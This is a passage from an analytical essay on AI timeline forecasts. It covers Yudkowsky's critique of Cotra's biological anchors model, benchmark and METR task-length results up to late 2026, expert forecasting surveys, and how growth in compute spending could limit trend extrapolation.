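Yudkowsky expected the resulting forecasts to be too late. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less compute, so an estimate based on current methods will usually be higher than what the first AGI needs. Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky argued that the rate of improvement it assumed was absurdly low. That rate implied that people could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using methods from before 2017 and only about twice as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of old and new language models suggests that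 the difference in compute is much larger.

Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median of about 2050 fell 30 years after her report, which fits the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to predict AI in about 30 years. Yudkowsky had made bad forecasts too. In 1999, aged 19, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

Moravec's earlier brain-based forecast, which put human-level AI at about 2010, had already failed. Yudkowsky did not think this was enough to dismiss Cotra's forecast. He wrote that past failures of similar arguments might justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism". A new argument could overcome the doubt if it avoided the old mistake, but he thought Cotra had repeated it.

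Events have supported him on the direction of the error, but less clearly on its cause. He expected AGI to come by a route Cotra had not imagined, unless it came very soon. So far, progress has come largely from training bigger neural networks with better methods, as her model assumed. Developers now widely use "mixture-of-experts", in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. He had named it as an example of a possible method that needed less computation, but added that he didn't expect it to go anywhere.

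*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit, citing test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before answering, as the kind of change he meant. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier model in the series had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A reader replied that test-time compute was largely a one-time gain, because a model that reasons for long enough soon costs more than a person. If so, it helps explain the fast progress since 2024 but doesn't guarantee that the pace will last.

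Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI was than a brain by looking at how other machines compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Another critic, David Schneider-Joseph, found a fault in this method that almost everyone had missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports his point that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of machine learning in 2020.

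One reader at Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had settled on a respectable date and would have changed other inputs to keep it. The reader noted that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events. Alexander replied that the study she used for algorithms was the only suitable one at the time, which left her little room to choose. Her motives are hard to test, but the wrong growth rate, which anyone can check, is enough to explain most of the difference.

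Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he valued it for giving a plausible range of dates. Cotra's range has held up better than her median, since it always included a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031.

### The state of AI in late 2026

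Recent test scores have risen even faster than those that surprised forecasters in 2022. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had by then corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

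ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The gap shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

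The research organisation METR uses tasks closer to real work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on these tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. At that success rate, someone still has to find the failures. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). By May 2026 the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

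Evidence from ordinary firms is less dramatic. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently only one of the limits on how much useful software people produced.

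AI's contribution to AI research is harder to judge. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, although people still supervised the work and the company's own models made the ratings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that choosing and judging research remains harder for AI than carrying it out.

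Experts have not moved their dates for AGI as much as one might expect from the test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and superforecasters. The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

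The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) says that recent test results suggest the median expert on its panel is still substantially underestimating near-term progress. People can expect both high scores and distant AGI without contradiction if they think the tests leave out much of what professionals do. But those who have repeatedly underestimated recent scores should be less sure how long AI will take to do the rest.

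Panel members predicted what share of the panel would later choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of events. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, objected that this share is not a probability. Someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario is not necessarily giving that scenario a 30 percent chance.

### Tests, practical use and money

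The record of forecasts so far could fit a simple rule that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical use. If so, one could discount sceptics' forecasts of what AI will be able to do and optimists' forecasts of what it will change. The table compares the main forecasts with this rule.

| Forecast | Subject | Outcome | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Test scores | Faster than forecast | Yes |
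| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Test scores | Faster | Yes |
| Lyft and Tesla, 2016–2019 | Use of driverless cars | Slower | Yes |
| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi service | Faster | No |
| *AI 2027*, predictions for 2025 | Mostly test scores and similar measures | Slower | No |
| Cotra and Wildeford, predictions for 2025 | AI companies' revenue | Faster | No |

The last row comes from *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay by Matthews, a former journalist who dismissed worries about AI in 2015 and has since changed his mind. He reports that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted 2025 very accurately, and that their main error was to expect too little revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says investment is on course for $650 to $700 billion.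 His examples show that practical forecasts can be too low, but not how the average optimist did, since he works for the foundation that published Cotra's report and chose forecasters who had done well.

Forecasts of spending on single models have also been too low. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

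The data therefore don't support a general rule about tests and practical use. The subject of a forecast and who made it explain the errors somewhat better. Forecasters have underestimated progress in language and mathematics and the money AI attracts, and overestimated progress in machines that must act safely in the physical world. Companies selling a product and writers who expected AGI soon tended to predict advances too early, while Brooks and the superforecasters tended to predict them too late. Both patterns come from a small number of cases, many of which depend on the same surprise, the success of large language models.

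### Whether extrapolating the rise repeats the old mistake

Sceptics who extrapolated from decades of failure did not foresee AI's recent progress, and people who now extrapolate from that progress could likewise fail to foresee when it stops. Yudkowsky warned that after the fact someone will always find a trend that predicted what happened, although nobody could have known beforehand which trend to follow.

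The two extrapolations still differ, because a rising score at least shows movement, while a record of "no AGI yet" looks the same one year before success as it does fifty years before. Extending trends has also worked fairly well elsewhere, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs. In the discussion at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said that such predictions have a pretty good record, and gave computer chips and solar panels as examples. Another commenter added that predictions that a trend will stop have been much less reliable, even though every trend stops eventually.

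Alexander suggested giving equal chances to progress slower than the trend, roughly on it and faster than it. He thinks the trend leads to AGI within five to ten years, so the last two cases together make AGI in that time about 66 percent likely. The estimate is weakest in assuming that the trend leads to AGI at all. Someone who sees only an even chance that the measured abilities are the ones AGI requires would halve the figure to about 33 percent, then add the chance of reaching AGI another way. Fusion forecasts had the same problem, because researchers tracked one obstacle very accurately while others remained.

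The table extrapolates from METR's figures to show when models would complete longer tasks with a 50% success rate, starting from 16 hours in March 2026. It assumes that task length doubles either every four months, which matches several estimates of the recent rate, or every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019.

| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
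|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Choosing one rate over the other changes the forecast by less than two years. It matters much more whether success on well-defined software tasks carries over to work with unclear goals and slow feedback, which these measurements cannot show.

The trend also depends on spending growth that cannot continue for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of it is for AI. At that rate of growth, their spending would pass $7 trillion in 2030, or about a fifth of the American economy. Long before then, the companies would have to show revenue on a similar scale, and power stations and chip factories take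 years to build.

In a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thought a financial crash would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on. Another commenter replied that exponential growth in compute requires more and more chip factories, and that without new investment the industry would add about the same amount of compute every year. Total compute would still grow, but each doubling would take longer than the last. The second argument is stronger, because keeping existing data centres running would not sustain exponential growth.

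If spending on the largest training runs levelled off, compute would grow only as chips got cheaper. If chip prices halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With algorithms still improving threefold each year, the combined growth would be a factor of about 4 a year, close to what Cotra expected in 2020, instead of 10.7. Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

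Slower growth in compute also lowers the yearly odds of AGI for anyone who counts each doubling of compute as one chance of reaching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute is growing fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings. If spending levelled off and growth came only from cheaper chips, there would be 0.4 doublings a year, or about a sixth as many chances. Someone who expects a slowdown around 2030 should therefore put more probability on the next few years than on any equally long period soon afterwards. If those years pass without AGI, the wait could become much longer.
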